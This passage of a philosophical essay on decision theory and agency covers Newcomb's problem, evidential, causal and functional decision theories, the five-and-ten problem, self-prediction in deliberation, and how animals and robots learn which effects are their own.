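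The system stores only its last move and whether it got any cheese. It does not list alternative moves, predict where they would lead, or represent its own choosing, so it fails both the options condition and the decision condition of the self-model thesis.

A content recommender could do the same on a larger scale. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposal to make recommenders safer by having them maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of actual clicks. If the designers fitted that model to past data about users, a change in how recommendations affect people's opinions would change the predicted clicks, and therefore the system's recommendations. The recommender would then adapt to its own influence on people, which the proposal was meant to prevent. To detect this, a researcher needs to know how the recommender's policy responds to such a change, but not whether the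 recommender represents its recommendations as options.

Sometimes the adaptation happens outside the device. Kenton and colleagues imagine replacing a heater with a cooler. An existing thermostat would still switch it on in a cold room, so the thermostat is not an agent. But designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, because the training process adapts to a changed environment but the trained program generally does not. Any self-model involved in designing the thermostat would belong to the designers.

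A system can also meet all three conditions of the self-model thesis and fail to adapt. Suppose a robot represents left and right as its options, represents its own decision as determining which one it takes, and moves right because it calculates a 0.82 chance of cheese. If it can't learn about the ice, it will keep moving right after the chance of slipping rises to 0.9. It would switch to the left at once if an engineer corrected its belief about the ice, so whether it passes the test depends on how the experimenter informs it of the change.

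A researcher's graph can include the system's own model. Sjölander adds one variable for an agent's subjective model of the world and another for its decision theory, the method it uses to turn that model into an act. For agents that consistently follow the standard theories, these two variables completely determine the act. The sensitivity condition then becomes the question of whether the act would change if an experimenter intervened on the agent's representation of its own options and left its decision theory alone. Deleting "left" from the robot's list of options would be a better test of this than changing its belief about the ice, because that belief is about the world rather than the robot's options.

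### Two experiments with Newcomb's problem

An agent's model of its situation needs a variable that stands for the agent's choice. In the mouse's case, this variable could be either the move or the rule that produces the move, since both lead to the same answer. In Newcomb's problem, they lead to different answers.

The philosopher Robert Nozick first published the problem in 1969. A participant faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. They can take only the opaque box or both boxes. Beforehand, a predictor with a 99% success rate examined the participant and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that they would take only that box. The participant knows all this, but not what the predictor predicted.

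MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, draw this as a mechanised graph. Leaving out the predictor's method, its main arrows are:

```
Rule → Act → Payoff
Rule → Prediction → Payoff
```

The participant's rule influences both their action and the prediction. The action does not affect the prediction, because the predictor has already made it.

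Intervening on the act cuts the arrow from the rule to the act. The chance that the opaque box is full, f, is then the same whatever the participant does:

```
One box:    f × $1,000,000
Two boxes:  f × $1,000,000 + $1,000
```

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 for every value of f. Intervening on the rule leaves all the arrows in place, so the prediction changes along with the act:

```
One box:    (0.99 × $1,000,000) + (0.01 × $0)     = $990,000
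Two boxes:  (0.99 × $1,000) + (0.01 × $1,001,000) = $11,000
```

Both calculations are correct, and each corresponds to a possible experiment. MacDermott and colleagues note that researchers could measure the effects of acts by randomly assigning them to participants, as long as the predictor could not foresee the assignments. This experiment would show that taking both boxes earns $1,000 more. If the researchers instead assigned rules before the predictor examined anyone, they would find that the one-boxing rule earned $979,000 more. The dispute is about which experiment a participant should consider when choosing.

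The second calculation also assumes that the predictor's accuracy comes from detecting the rule. Sjölander separates traits that a person's decision theory does not affect, such as age and education, from signs that it might affect, such as eye movements and brain activity. Let Δ be the increase in the chance of a two-box prediction when a policy-maker switches someone from a one-boxing to a two-boxing theory. Sjölander shows that the two-boxing theory does better if Δ is smaller than the ratio of the two sums, here $1,000 / $1,000,000 = 0.001.

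If the predictor relies only on traits like age and education, Δ is zero, and switching everyone to the two-boxing theory would earn each person $1,000 more. If the predictor detects the theory itself with 99% accuracy, Δ is 0.98, and the same switch would cost each person $979,000. A 99% success rate could in principle arise either way, so a participant who knows only the success rate can't tell whether the switch would gain or lose money.

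### Three decision theories

Decision theorists disagree about which calculation a rational participant should use. MacDermott and colleagues distinguish the main theories by the variables they condition on and the variables they intervene on:

```
Evidential:  expected payoff given (act, observations)
Causal:      expected payoff given (do(act), observations)
Functional:  expected payoff given (do(rule))
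```

An *evidential* decision theorist treats taking one box as evidence that they probably have a one-boxing rule, and therefore that the predictor probably filled the opaque box. The expected payoffs are again $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both, but the theorist calculates them without imagining any intervention. A *causal* decision theorist sets the act by intervention, ignores what it would reveal about its causes, and takes both boxes.

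In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose that an agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results. MacDermott and colleagues restate the theory as an intervention on the agent's rule. In their version, the agent does not condition on what it has observed, and it treats anything that follows logically from its rule as an effect of that rule.

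Two other problems show the effect of each feature. In the first, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor has filled the second box if it predicted that the participant would take only that box on seeing it full. An evidential theorist who sees the million takes both boxes, because the choice provides no further evidence about whether the money is there. A functional theorist takes only the second box, because the predictor responded to the participant's rule for this situation.

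The second problem is a prisoner's dilemma between two programs with the same source code. Each program scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. An intervention on one program's rule has no physical effect on the other, so a causal theorist defects even when choosing between rules. A functional theorist reasons that the same code must give the same output in both programs, and cooperates.

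| Decision theory | Newcomb's problem | Both boxes transparent | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Causal | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Causal, choosing a rule and ignoring observations | One box | One box | Defect |
| Functional | One box | One box | Cooperate |

In the original problem, choosing between rules is enough to justify taking one box. When both boxes are transparent, the agent must also leave what it sees out of the calculation. Otherwise, once it sees the million, it will conclude that the second box is full whichever rule it picks. Neither version requires the unusual idea of logical effects, which a functional theorist needs only in order to cooperate with its twin.

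### The case for each theory

Evidential theorists nearly always leave Newcomb's problem as millionaires, while causal theorists almost never do. Evidential theorists cite this in favor of their theory, in an argument known as "why ain'cha rich?" Their theory also needs only ordinary statistics about what happened to similar people. The smoking lesion problem shows its weakness. With the invented figures above, an evidential theorist would see that 25% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers get cancer, and might give up smoking to avoid a risk that smoking does not affect.

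In Sjölander's graph of the problem, however, the lesion does not influence people's decision theories or their models of the world. If everyone strictly applied evidential or causal decision theory, the lesion could not influence who smoked, and smoking would no longer be evidence of the lesion. The statistics must therefore come partly from people who decide in some other way, and may not apply to someone who has carefully worked through the calculation.

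Two-boxers reply to the argument from wealth that one-boxers are richer because the predictor gave them fuller boxes, and that they would have been richer still had they taken both. A fair comparison is between two people whose opaque boxes have the same contents, and the one who takes both boxes always leaves with $1,000 more. On this view, Newcomb's problem rewards people for having had a particular disposition when the predictor examined them, and it is too late to acquire that disposition once the boxes have been filled.

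Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, defends two-boxing by describing how the problem could happen in practice. The predictor does not have to be nearly perfect, because with these payoffs evidential theory favours one box whenever the accuracy exceeds 50.05%. Neal argues that a predictor could do well enough by using statistical patterns in people's histories and characteristics. Participants have plenty of time to think after the predictor fills the boxes, and Neal argues that they can reconsider a view they already had and reach a quite different conclusion. He makes this point in reply to philosophers who hold that the later choice only reveals the earlier view.

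This is convincing for a predictor that uses broad statistics, since it will usually fail to anticipate a change of mind, but less convincing for one that is almost always right, since it must have anticipated most such changes. Neal reaches a different conclusion about the near-perfect predictor. He argues that it would need to simulate the participant's thoughts, and he assumes a functionalist view on which the simulation would be conscious and unable to tell that it was not the real participant.

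Causal theory then recommends taking one box. Suppose a participant thinks there is an even chance of being the simulation, and cares about what the real participant receives. If they are the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to add $1,000,000. If they are real, it costs them $1,000. The expected advantage of taking one box is (0.5 × $1,000,000) − (0.5 × $1,000) = $499,500. The same reasoning would apply to a program, conscious or not, that could not tell whether the predictor was running it as a test.

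The best argument for functional theory is that it gives an agent the benefit of a binding commitment without needing anything to enforce it. In the version with transparent boxes, evidential and causal theorists expect to win $11,000, since the predictor usually foresees that they would take both boxes and leaves the second one empty. Before the prediction, either would gladly accept a binding commitment to take only the second box if it held the million. They could still take the $1,000 if it did not, so their expected winnings would rise to (0.99 × $1,000,000) + (0.01 × $1,000) = $990,010. A functional theorist acts as though already committed, and so expects to win the same amount.

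Critics can reply that a person who already sees the million gives up a guaranteed $1,000 for nothing. Researchers can measure the effects of acts and rules by assigning them to people, but MacDermott and colleagues observe that nobody has explained, even in principle, how to discover the effects of the "logical" interventions that functional theory relies on. They suggest that an evidential theory applied to rules, without conditioning on observations, would probably work as well for most purposes.

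### How far an action can come apart from its mechanism

Drescher has remarked that Pearl's formalism models free will rather than mechanical choice. Calculating with do(act) treats the act as set from outside, with no causes inside the agent. But in a real choice, the agent's rule produces the act, and the causal arrow between them stays intact.

Jessica Taylor, who writes on the theory of agency, similarly distinguishes "my action" from "the action of the computer embodying me". The two normally match, and Taylor considers this part of what it means for an agent to run on a particular computer. But someone could add a circuit that overrides the computer's output at noon. The agent could still make a decision then, but it would not affect the output. Overriding the computer and making a decision are therefore different interventions, even when they produce the same output. Applying the do-operator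 to an act is more like overriding the computer than making a decision.

Taylor's example in *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* shows where the separation fails. A robot learns that its source code is a program called A. It believes that it can take action X or action Y, and it takes X. Later it simulates A with the same observations and finds that A outputs X. The robot can still say that it considered Y, but it cannot consistently suppose that it ran A, that A works as it does, and that it took Y. Before it decides, the robot usually doesn't know what A will output, so it can consider both actions without contradicting anything it knows. Taylor has suggested one solution, in which a different choice of policy implies different source code, so a robot imagining Y also imagines being a different program.

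An agent can therefore leave its mechanism out of its calculations when the mechanism affects the outcome only through the act. The mouse's rule affects the cheese only by moving the mouse, so the mouse gets the same 0.82 and 0.18 whether it imagines changing its move or changing its rule. Most everyday choices are probably similar. For example, someone deciding whether to take the bus doesn't need to consider their neurons.

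The calculation becomes less reliable when something else responds to the mechanism, as an accurate predictor does. The agent then needs to add at least one variable to its model to represent its own rule, and it needs some idea of how strongly others respond to that rule. It still does not need to represent its circuitry or code in detail. Two-boxers would say that even here the agent should treat the rule's influence on the prediction as settled by the time it chooses. But they can accept that an agent choosing its rule in advance should take that influence into account.

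MacDermott and colleagues expect artificial systems to face such situations more often than people do, because others can copy or inspect their code. A program that represented only its actions could meet all three conditions of the self-model thesis and still badly misjudge what would happen if other programs had read its code.

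## Deciding while able to predict one's own decision

A program whose code others can read may also be able to read its own. The decision condition doesn't require this ability, only that a system represent its own decision as what determines which option it takes. But a system that represents its decision process in enough detail can work out what it will do before it has chosen, and this can lead it to choose badly even in a simple case, such as by taking a $5 bill instead of a $10 bill.

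### The five-and-ten problem

*Embedded Agency* describes an agent that can take either bill and cares only about money. The agent has a copy of its own source code and of the code for its world, a short program that pays out whatever amount the agent picks. Instead of comparing 5 with 10, the agent looks for a proof about where each choice leads:

```
Search for a proof of a statement of the form
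    "If I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y",
    where x and y are each $0, $5 or $10, and x is more than y.
If the search succeeds, take the $5. Otherwise, take the $10.
```

If the agent searches for long enough, it always finds a proof of the statement S, "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0." It then takes the $5, even though the $10 bill is worth more.

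Two facts about logic make this possible. The first is that in formal logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so "if I take the $10, I get $0" is true of any agent that does not take the $10. The second is Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to formal systems that can reason about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", it can also prove S. This is surprising because the quoted statement leaves open whether S has a proof.

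The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose S has a proof.
2. The agent's search will then succeed, so the agent will take the $5.
3. The world will pay $5, which makes the first half of S true.
4. The agent will not take the $10, which makes the second half of S true as well.
5. So if S has a proof, S is true.
6. The agent can prove step 5 itself, because it has the code for both programs. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove S.
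7. The agent's search succeeds, and it takes the $5.

Each of these steps is correct. S is true in the logician's sense, but the agent cannot use it to work out what would happen if it took the $10. *Embedded Agency* calls the proof "spurious". More thinking would not help the agent, because its proof is valid and its own choice makes the conclusion true.

Agents that use probabilities instead of proofs have a similar problem. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) points out that a deterministic agent that knows enough about itself gives probability zero to every action it will not take. An evidential agent then cannot condition on those actions, because doing so requires dividing by zero.

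People seem to have no difficulty deciding when they can predict their own choice. Someone who is sure they will take the $10 might think, "I'd have to be blind to take the $5." This prediction is odd, but they still see that the $5 is worth less. The agent in the problem makes an equally odd prediction about taking the $10, which is the bill it should take, so it leaves the $10 and never finds out that the prediction is wrong.

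### Repairs and their costs

One repair is to have the agent search for proofs about the two payoffs, shortest first, and use the first one it finds to choose the more valuable bill. In this simple world it will take the $10, because the shortest proof gives the correct amounts. However, a programmer could replace the world with a complicated program that always pays the same amounts as before. The correct proof would then have to cover the added complexity, while a spurious proof could leave it out and so be shorter.

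Adding some uncertainty does not reliably help either. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can find the same spurious proof about that 95%. Soares and Fallenstein also describe an agent that will take the best action only if cosmic rays damage its circuits. When it considers the cases in which it takes that action, it has been damaged in all of them. If such an agent would pay $8 to undo the damage, it would value taking the $10 at $10 − $8 = $2 and would take the $5 instead.

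A more promising approach is to make the agent occasionally act at random, so that it learns from experience what each action leads to. If it picks the other bill 2% of the time, it will soon discover that the $10 bill pays $10. After that, the random choices cost it an average of 2% × $5 = $0.10 per choice. The agent must not be able to predict when it will experiment, or it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing about the rest.

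Experimenting does an agent more harm when others can predict its behavior. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. A single random theft might go well, since the interviewer could not have foreseen it and might not hold it against the applicant. An applicant who concluded from this that stealing is worthwhile, and adopted it as a policy, would not get the job.

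The agent could also set its action from outside with the do-operator. It would then calculate $5 for one bill and $10 for the other, and take the $10. Soares and Fallenstein accept that this may be good enough in practice, but they doubt that it always identifies the best action. A computer's action arises from a huge number of transistors, and it is not obvious which part of a detailed model counts as "the action". A simpler model without the transistors might miss that some actions take more computation and could overheat the machine. They would prefer a logical intervention like the one functional decision theory uses, but had no satisfactory formal account of one.

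### An oracle that sometimes answers at random

Setting the action from outside also gives an agent no way to predict others who are trying to predict it. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that can read each other's code. If each simulates the other, neither simulation ever finishes. If both could predict perfectly, the first would always pick the same as the second, and the second would always pick the opposite of the first, which is impossible.

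*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids the contradiction by allowing some predictions to be random. The oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than p?" It must answer yes if the probability is higher than p and no if it is lower, but it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p.

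Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether its own chance of outputting 1 is greater than 0.5, then does the opposite. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and if the oracle always answered no, the program would always output 1, so either answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.5, which is the one case in which the oracle may answer at random. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a single oracle can answer every question of this kind consistently.

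An agent can also use the oracle to choose. In the five-and-ten problem, suppose $10 has a utility of 1 and $5 has a utility of 0.5. The agent writes a small program that outputs 1 with a probability that depends on the difference:

```
(utility of taking the $10 − utility of taking the $5 + 1) / 2
    = (1 − 0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75
```

The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than 0.5, and takes the $10 if the answer is yes. In Matching Pennies, players using the same method each choose heads half the time. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. Fallenstein and colleagues show that players using such an oracle always reach an equilibrium.

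No ordinary program could do everything the oracle does, although Fallenstein and colleagues show how to compute suitable answers for certain limited sets of questions. A more important limitation for the five-and-ten problem is that the agent gets the right answer because its designers have given it a correct model of what each bill would pay. The oracle lets agents predict each other and themselves without contradiction, but it does not explain how an agent could work out what would follow from an action it will not take.

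### Does deliberation exclude prediction?

Philosophers have asked whether a person can predict a choice while making it. For example, can someone choosing between red and white wine think, while still deciding, that they are 70% likely to choose the red? Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi both argued that they should not. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) defends a weak thesis that people must regard each of their options as a serious possibility, and so cannot be certain of not choosing it. He also defends a strong thesis that they should not assign any probabilities to their options at all.

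Spohn's argument starts from the idea that people's probabilities show up in the bets they will accept. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, illustrates it with an action A that the person likes less than the alternative, by 4 units of value. A bet that costs 10 and pays 15 if they do A offers a net gain of 5, enough to make A worth doing. A bet that costs 4 and pays 6 offers a gain of only 2, which isn't enough. Both bets have the same odds (10/15 = 4/6), so someone betting according to a probability would treat them alike. This person accepts the first and rejects the second, which suggests that they have no probability for doing A. Spohn adds that such a probability would play no role in the decision anyway, because people choose the option they like best however likely they are to choose it.

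Levi's argument also uses bets. Suppose the person prefers red wine, and a friend offers a bet that pays $10 if they choose it.

1. The person can take the bet and choose red, so they lose nothing by paying any price up to $10.
2. If their probability is the highest price they would pay divided by the prize, their probability of choosing red is 10/10 = 1.
3. They are therefore certain that they will not choose white, and by the weak thesis white is no longer one of their options.
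4. The same reasoning applies to any choice, so the rules of rational choice would never rule out an available option.
5. Such rules are pointless unless they sometimes rule something out, so people should not assign probabilities to their current options.

Levi's view is that a person could have these probabilities, but they would be "a useless epiphenomenon" for deliberation. He does not claim that they are contradictory.

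Rabinowicz objects to the first two steps. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may be happy to swerve and accelerate, but would not accelerate without being sure of swerving. Similarly, someone may be willing to take the bet and choose red, but should not pay $10 for the bet alone if they have any doubt about choosing red. Levi replies that a person who controls both the bet and the wine has no room for such doubt, and that a person who does have doubts is not deliberating. This seems right if they settle both questions at once, but is less convincing if the friend offers the bet while they are still deciding on the wine.

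Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rejects the link between probabilities and bets. He is confident he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars for it, he would probably lie awake worrying. The bet would change the probability it was supposed to measure, but that does not mean there was no probability before. Hájek also points out that people can be certain they will choose rationally without yet knowing which option is rational, and certain they won't choose white wine while still being able to. Levi's ban would also extend to other beliefs. Under it, someone choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, who knows their wife will worry only if they go to Iraq, could not estimate how likely she is to worry.

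A case that Andy Egan devised answers Spohn's claim that these probabilities have nothing to do. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, analyses it in detail. You can shoot a bad king. Killing him is worth +10, shooting and missing is worth −10, and not shooting is worth 0. A brain lesion that 30% of people have would make you miss. It also makes people more willing to shoot, so 70% of those with the lesion shoot, compared with 10% of everyone else. At first, shooting looks like a good idea:

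```
Before considering what you will do:  (0.7 × 10) + (0.3 × −10)   = 4
If you learn that you will shoot:     (0.25 × 10) + (0.75 × −10) = −5
```

The second line uses the fact that 75% of the people who shoot have the lesion. As you lean towards shooting, you gain evidence that you would miss. Joyce, a causal decision theorist, concludes that you should keep revising your estimates until they settle, rather than act on the first calculation. They settle when you think you have a 50% chance of having the lesion and both options are worth 0. A prediction of your own action is useful here because it is evidence about what the action would cause. Such cases are rare, but a single one refutes the claim that these predictions can never be useful.

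Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, argue that much of this dispute is about words. Frank Ramsey, who defined degrees of belief by the gambles people accept, would call a half-formed plan to drink red wine an intention, while Joyce counts it as partly a belief about what one will do. Liu and Price also imagine a person whose phone estimates the probability of everything its owner might do next. If the person and phone together count as an agent, that agent clearly has probabilities for its current options. They find that both sides agree on what Joyce calls evidential autonomy, which lets people who are deliberating ignore evidence about what they are likely to do. Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, likewise describes the idea as a claim about which evidence it is rational to consider.

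That version is also more useful for artificial systems. A program can easily store 0.7 as the probability of its next output, so it would be strange to claim that it can't have such a probability. The issue is how the program uses it. Joyce considers "I am likely to do this, so I should" a fallacy in every case. The five-and-ten agent makes a closely related mistake, because its low estimate for the $10 depends on its not taking the $10.

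Predicting an action is also different from having decided on it. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) describes a thought experiment in which neuroscientists can control a student volunteer's thoughts and behaviour through a brain chip. They announce that they will send the student for a walk at lunchtime. The student believes them and so expects to go, but has not weighed any reasons for going.

### Hearing a prediction of one's own choice

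In 1960 Donald MacKay, a physicist who studied the brain, considered predictions made by examining a person's brain. Suppose a scientist knows the exact state of my brain and correctly predicts that I will choose the red wine. If the scientist tells me and I believe it, my brain changes, so the prediction is now based on out-of-date information. The scientist could allow for this by finding a prediction that would come true if I believed it, but that prediction might be false if I didn't. MacKay concluded that no prediction of my choice is one I would be right to believe and wrong to disbelieve, even if my brain is completely deterministic and a silent observer can predict my choice perfectly.

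A program that moves left or right after reading a prediction of its move makes the possibilities clear:

| Program | Move if the prediction is "left" | Move if the prediction is "right" | Predictions that would come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrary | Right | Left | Neither |
| Compliant | Left | Right | Both |
| Indifferent | Left | Left | "Left" only |

Nobody can give the contrary program an accurate prediction. Any prediction given to the compliant program comes true, and *Embedded Agency* notes that a predictor can control such an agent by choosing which true prediction to reveal. MacKay's argument is weakest for the indifferent program, which moves left whether or not it believes the prediction, so the prediction "left" is correct either way. Many human choices are probably like this. For example, someone who loves red wine and hates white will order the red whatever anyone predicts.

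The philosopher of physics Jenann Ismael uses contrary devices, which do the opposite of whatever they are told they will do, to argue that determinism does not guarantee that a system could learn its own future. According to *Architects of Our Own Experience* (Evans, 2024), Ismael sees the laws of nature as patterns that our actions help to make up, not as "iron rails" that force us along. On this view, a person who defies a prediction does not break any law. The laws imply only that the person did not receive an accurate prediction in a form they would defy.

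However, the contrary program can defy predictions with one line of code, which reads the prediction and returns the other move. It doesn't compare options or represent its own decision, so it doesn't meet the self-model thesis's conditions for agency. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the claim that a free agent's choice may be unpredictable even to someone with full information about the agent. The contrary program shows that some predictions can be impossible even when the system is not free, or not an agent at all. An outside observer can still predict what the program will do, as long as the program does not read that prediction.

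David Velleman's idea of *epistemic freedom* concerns people's predictions about themselves. Most beliefs have to fit existing evidence. But if I know that believing I will choose red would lead me to choose it, and that the same is true of white, I can justifiably believe either, because whichever belief I adopt will turn out to be true. Ismael similarly describes choices as "wild cards" exempt from the usual rules of evidence. As Liu and Price explain, Joyce builds this into a model of deliberation in which a person's confidence that they will choose red rises as red comes to seem more attractive, and the rising confidence provides its own evidence. Joyce argues that this is not wishful thinking, because the belief does bring about the choice.

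A self-fulfilling prediction can still be a bad basis for a choice. The five-and-ten agent's proof is also self-fulfilling, and it costs the agent $5. In Joyce's model, people expect to choose an option because they first find it more attractive, whereas the $10 looks worthless to the five-and-ten agent because the agent will take the $5.

### Professor Procrastinate

In a 1986 example by Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, an editor asks Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He is the best person for the job, but if he accepts, he will probably keep putting the review off and never write it. If he declines, the editor will find someone almost as good. Suppose a review by Procrastinate is worth 10, a review by someone else is worth 6, and no review is worth 0. If he thinks there is a 30% chance that he would write it, accepting is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3, so he should decline. He should accept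 only if the chance is above 60%.

Some philosophers, known as possibilists, disagree and say he should accept, because he can accept and then write the review, and that is the best thing he can do. Actualists say he should decline, because he would not in fact write the review if he accepted.

The arguments against self-prediction do little to support possibilism. Levi allows people to predict their own later choices as they predict other people's. Joyce, too, limits evidential autonomy to actions that a person is deliberating about now and that depend only on the outcome of that deliberation. Ramsey thought that people could ask whether they would keep something up, but only by "dissociating" their future selves. Rabinowicz notes that one version of the betting argument would also rule out predicting future choices, which he takes as a sign that the argument proves too much.

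Procrastinate can therefore treat his later self as a mechanism and his reply to the editor as an open choice. He can then also consider ways to change the mechanism. For example, if agreeing to send a draft every Friday would raise the chance of a review to 70%, accepting on those terms would be worth 7, so he should accept.

However, Procrastinate should not use the prediction as an excuse. Once he has accepted and sits down to work, he is deciding whether to write the review, and "I probably won't" is no reason not to. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) allows some use of self-predictions, but argues that the standards an ideally rational and strong-willed person would meet still matter for people who fall short of them. On this view, Procrastinate may be right to decline, but it still matters that he ought to be able to write the review.

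It can be hard to tell what the present decision settles and what it leaves to the later self. Writing a review takes many sittings, and Procrastinate's decision today does not guarantee any of them. A reasonable test, suggested by Joyce's restriction, is whether today's decision would settle the matter. The searching tic-tac-toe program can safely assume that it will play well on later turns, because the same code will be running. A chess program that is nearly out of time should instead predict that it will play worse, and avoid positions that need careful play.

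### What the self-model has to leave open

A workable self-model can include the system's code and even a forecast of its decision. The person who is certain of taking the $10 still chooses well, because they value each bill by what it would pay and not by whether they will take it. Levi's weak thesis therefore seems too strong as a general rule. The system has to leave open which option it will take, but only while it is working out what each option would lead to. It can keep a forecast elsewhere, and sometimes it should, as when its choice is evidence of a brain lesion or when a predictor has acted on the system's decision rule, as in Newcomb's problem. If the forecast would change the decision, the system may be unable to make an accurate one, and a random answer may be the best available.

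Ignorance explains only some cases of this openness. *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* counts it as an advantage of epistemic accounts that they explain apparent freedom using only ordinary beliefs, and a critic could reply that the freedom is therefore only apparent. This is largely correct for a program that has not finished its calculation, because an observer with a faster computer could work out the answer first. But more information normally cures ignorance, whereas the five-and-ten agent chooses badly because of what it knows about itself, and no one could give the contrary program an accurate prediction of its choice.

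Even a deterministic system needs to represent several options as open to compare them properly, which gives the self-model thesis some support. This doesn't show that the system is an agent, because a one-line program that does the opposite of whatever it is told it will do also can't be given a correct prediction of its own behavior.

The five-and-ten problem also raises a difficulty for the thesis. The agent in it represents two options and represents its own code as what decides between them. Its choice depends on that representation. If an engineer gave it a false description of its code, in which it always takes the $10, its search would fail and it would take the $10. The agent therefore appears to meet all three conditions, yet it takes the $5. A program that compared 5 with 10 without representing its own decision would take the $10 every time.

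## Learning which events are one's own actions

The agent in the five-and-ten problem starts with a copy of its own code and knows which output is its own. A system that learns from experience may start with neither. It has to learn which of its inputs changed because of what it did and which would have changed anyway.

### Predicting and subtracting one's own effects

Animals face this problem whenever they move. When you turn your eyes, the image on your retina shifts much as it would if the room were moving, but the room seems to stay still. As Haggard explains in *Sense of Agency* (2026), the nineteenth-century scientist Hermann von Helmholtz thought the brain uses the command to the eye muscles to predict how the image will move, then subtracts that movement from the visual input before you become aware of it. Pressing gently on your eye moves it without the usual command, and the world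 appears to move.

The biologist Erich von Holst later called the part of the input that an animal's own action causes *reafference*, and the part that comes from outside *exafference*. Shaking a branch produces reafference in the skin and joints, while holding a branch as the wind shakes it produces exafference through the same receptors.

*Disentangling Reafferent Effects by Doing Nothing* (Wilkins and Stathis, 2023) describes an early experiment in which von Holst and a colleague put a fly inside a striped cylinder. When the cylinder turned, the fly turned to compensate. When the fly moved by itself inside a stationary cylinder, the stripes crossed its eyes in the same way, but it made no correction. The experimenters then rotated the fly's head by 180 degrees, which effectively swapped its eyes. The fly now turned the wrong way when the cylinder turned, and began to spin when it moved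 by itself. If its nervous system only switched off the reflex during movement, swapping the eyes should not have made it spin. The spin suggests that the nervous system predicts movement in a particular direction and corrects for any mismatch.

The *comparator model* describes this as a procedure:

1. The motor system sends a command to the muscles and a copy of the command, the *efference copy*, to a predictive model.
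2. The predictive model estimates the command's sensory effects.
3. A comparator subtracts this estimate from the actual input.
4. The system attributes whatever is left to the outside world.

Haggard sees two problems with the model as an account of human experience. First, when everything happens as predicted, the comparator's output is zero, and it is unclear how that could produce the positive feeling of having done something. Second, people seem to reconstruct some of their actions afterwards. In one type of experiment, participants press a key while watching a rotating clock hand, then judge when they pressed it. They judge the press to have happened slightly later when it causes a tone. When a press was very likely to produce a tone, this shift appeared even on trials without one, which suggests that it came from prediction. When a tone was less likely, the shift appeared only on trials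 with a tone, so the tone must have changed how participants perceived a press they had already made.

The first difficulty does not matter for functional agency, which requires no feeling. Even so, the comparator model gives the self-model thesis little support. An efference copy carries a command that the motor system has already issued, so it does not have to represent any alternatives, and even flies seem to have efference copies.

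### Learning by comparison with doing nothing

The comparator needs a model that predicts only the effects of the system's own commands, but a learning system always experiences those effects mixed with everything else. Wilkins and Stathis give the example of a two-legged robot whose designers trained its predictive model on a flat floor. The robot could then walk on slopes, but the model included the pull of gravity in the expected effects of the robot's own steps. They point out that it would therefore fail on Mars.

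Their solution is to compare each action with doing nothing:

```
Effect of action a in situation x =
    expected next observation after a
    − expected next observation after doing nothing
```

Suppose an agent tries to step into a neighbouring space that is free 70% of the time. Its action moves it one step if the space is free and has no effect otherwise. The average effect is 0.7 steps, but the actual effect is always 0 or 1, so the agent has to estimate the effect separately for each situation. Wilkins and Stathis train one neural network to predict the total change after any action, including doing nothing. The prediction for doing nothing gives the change due to external causes, and subtracting it from the prediction for an action gives the change due to the agent.

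Wilkins and Stathis tested this in three simulated environments. In one, the agent pushed a cart to balance a pole, and the network correctly treated gravity as external. In the Atari game Freeway, the network separated the movement of the chicken that the agent controlled from the movement of the passing cars. The third environment copied an experiment with apes on a rotating platform. The agent and its platform sometimes turned in opposite directions, so the view hardly changed, but the network still estimated both rotations. The results are mainly graphs and images, which show that the separation is possible but give less evidence of how accurate it is.

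The method assumes that the outside world would change the same way whatever the agent did. A designer also has to specify which action counts as doing nothing. Other researchers have objected that doing nothing has effects too, and Wilkins and Stathis reply that those effects belong to the environment. This baseline is reasonable for a learning algorithm but fits poorly with ordinary ideas about action. By this definition, a driver who decides to let go of the wheel has no effect on where the car goes next. Under the self-model thesis, letting go would count as one of the driver's options.

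Robots can also learn models of their own bodies. *Understanding the Sense of Self through Robotics* (Prescott, Vogeley and Wykowska, 2024) reviews many examples, including a star-shaped robot built by Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson. The robot moved its joints and compared how its body tilted with the predictions of several candidate body models. It then chose movements for which the models predicted different tilts, and used the best model to work out how to walk. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot revised its model and found a new way to walk. Other robots have learned the layout of their bodies by touching themselves. Prescott and colleagues caution that most robots have little or no artificial skin and barely sense their internal state, so their body models are poorer than an animal's.

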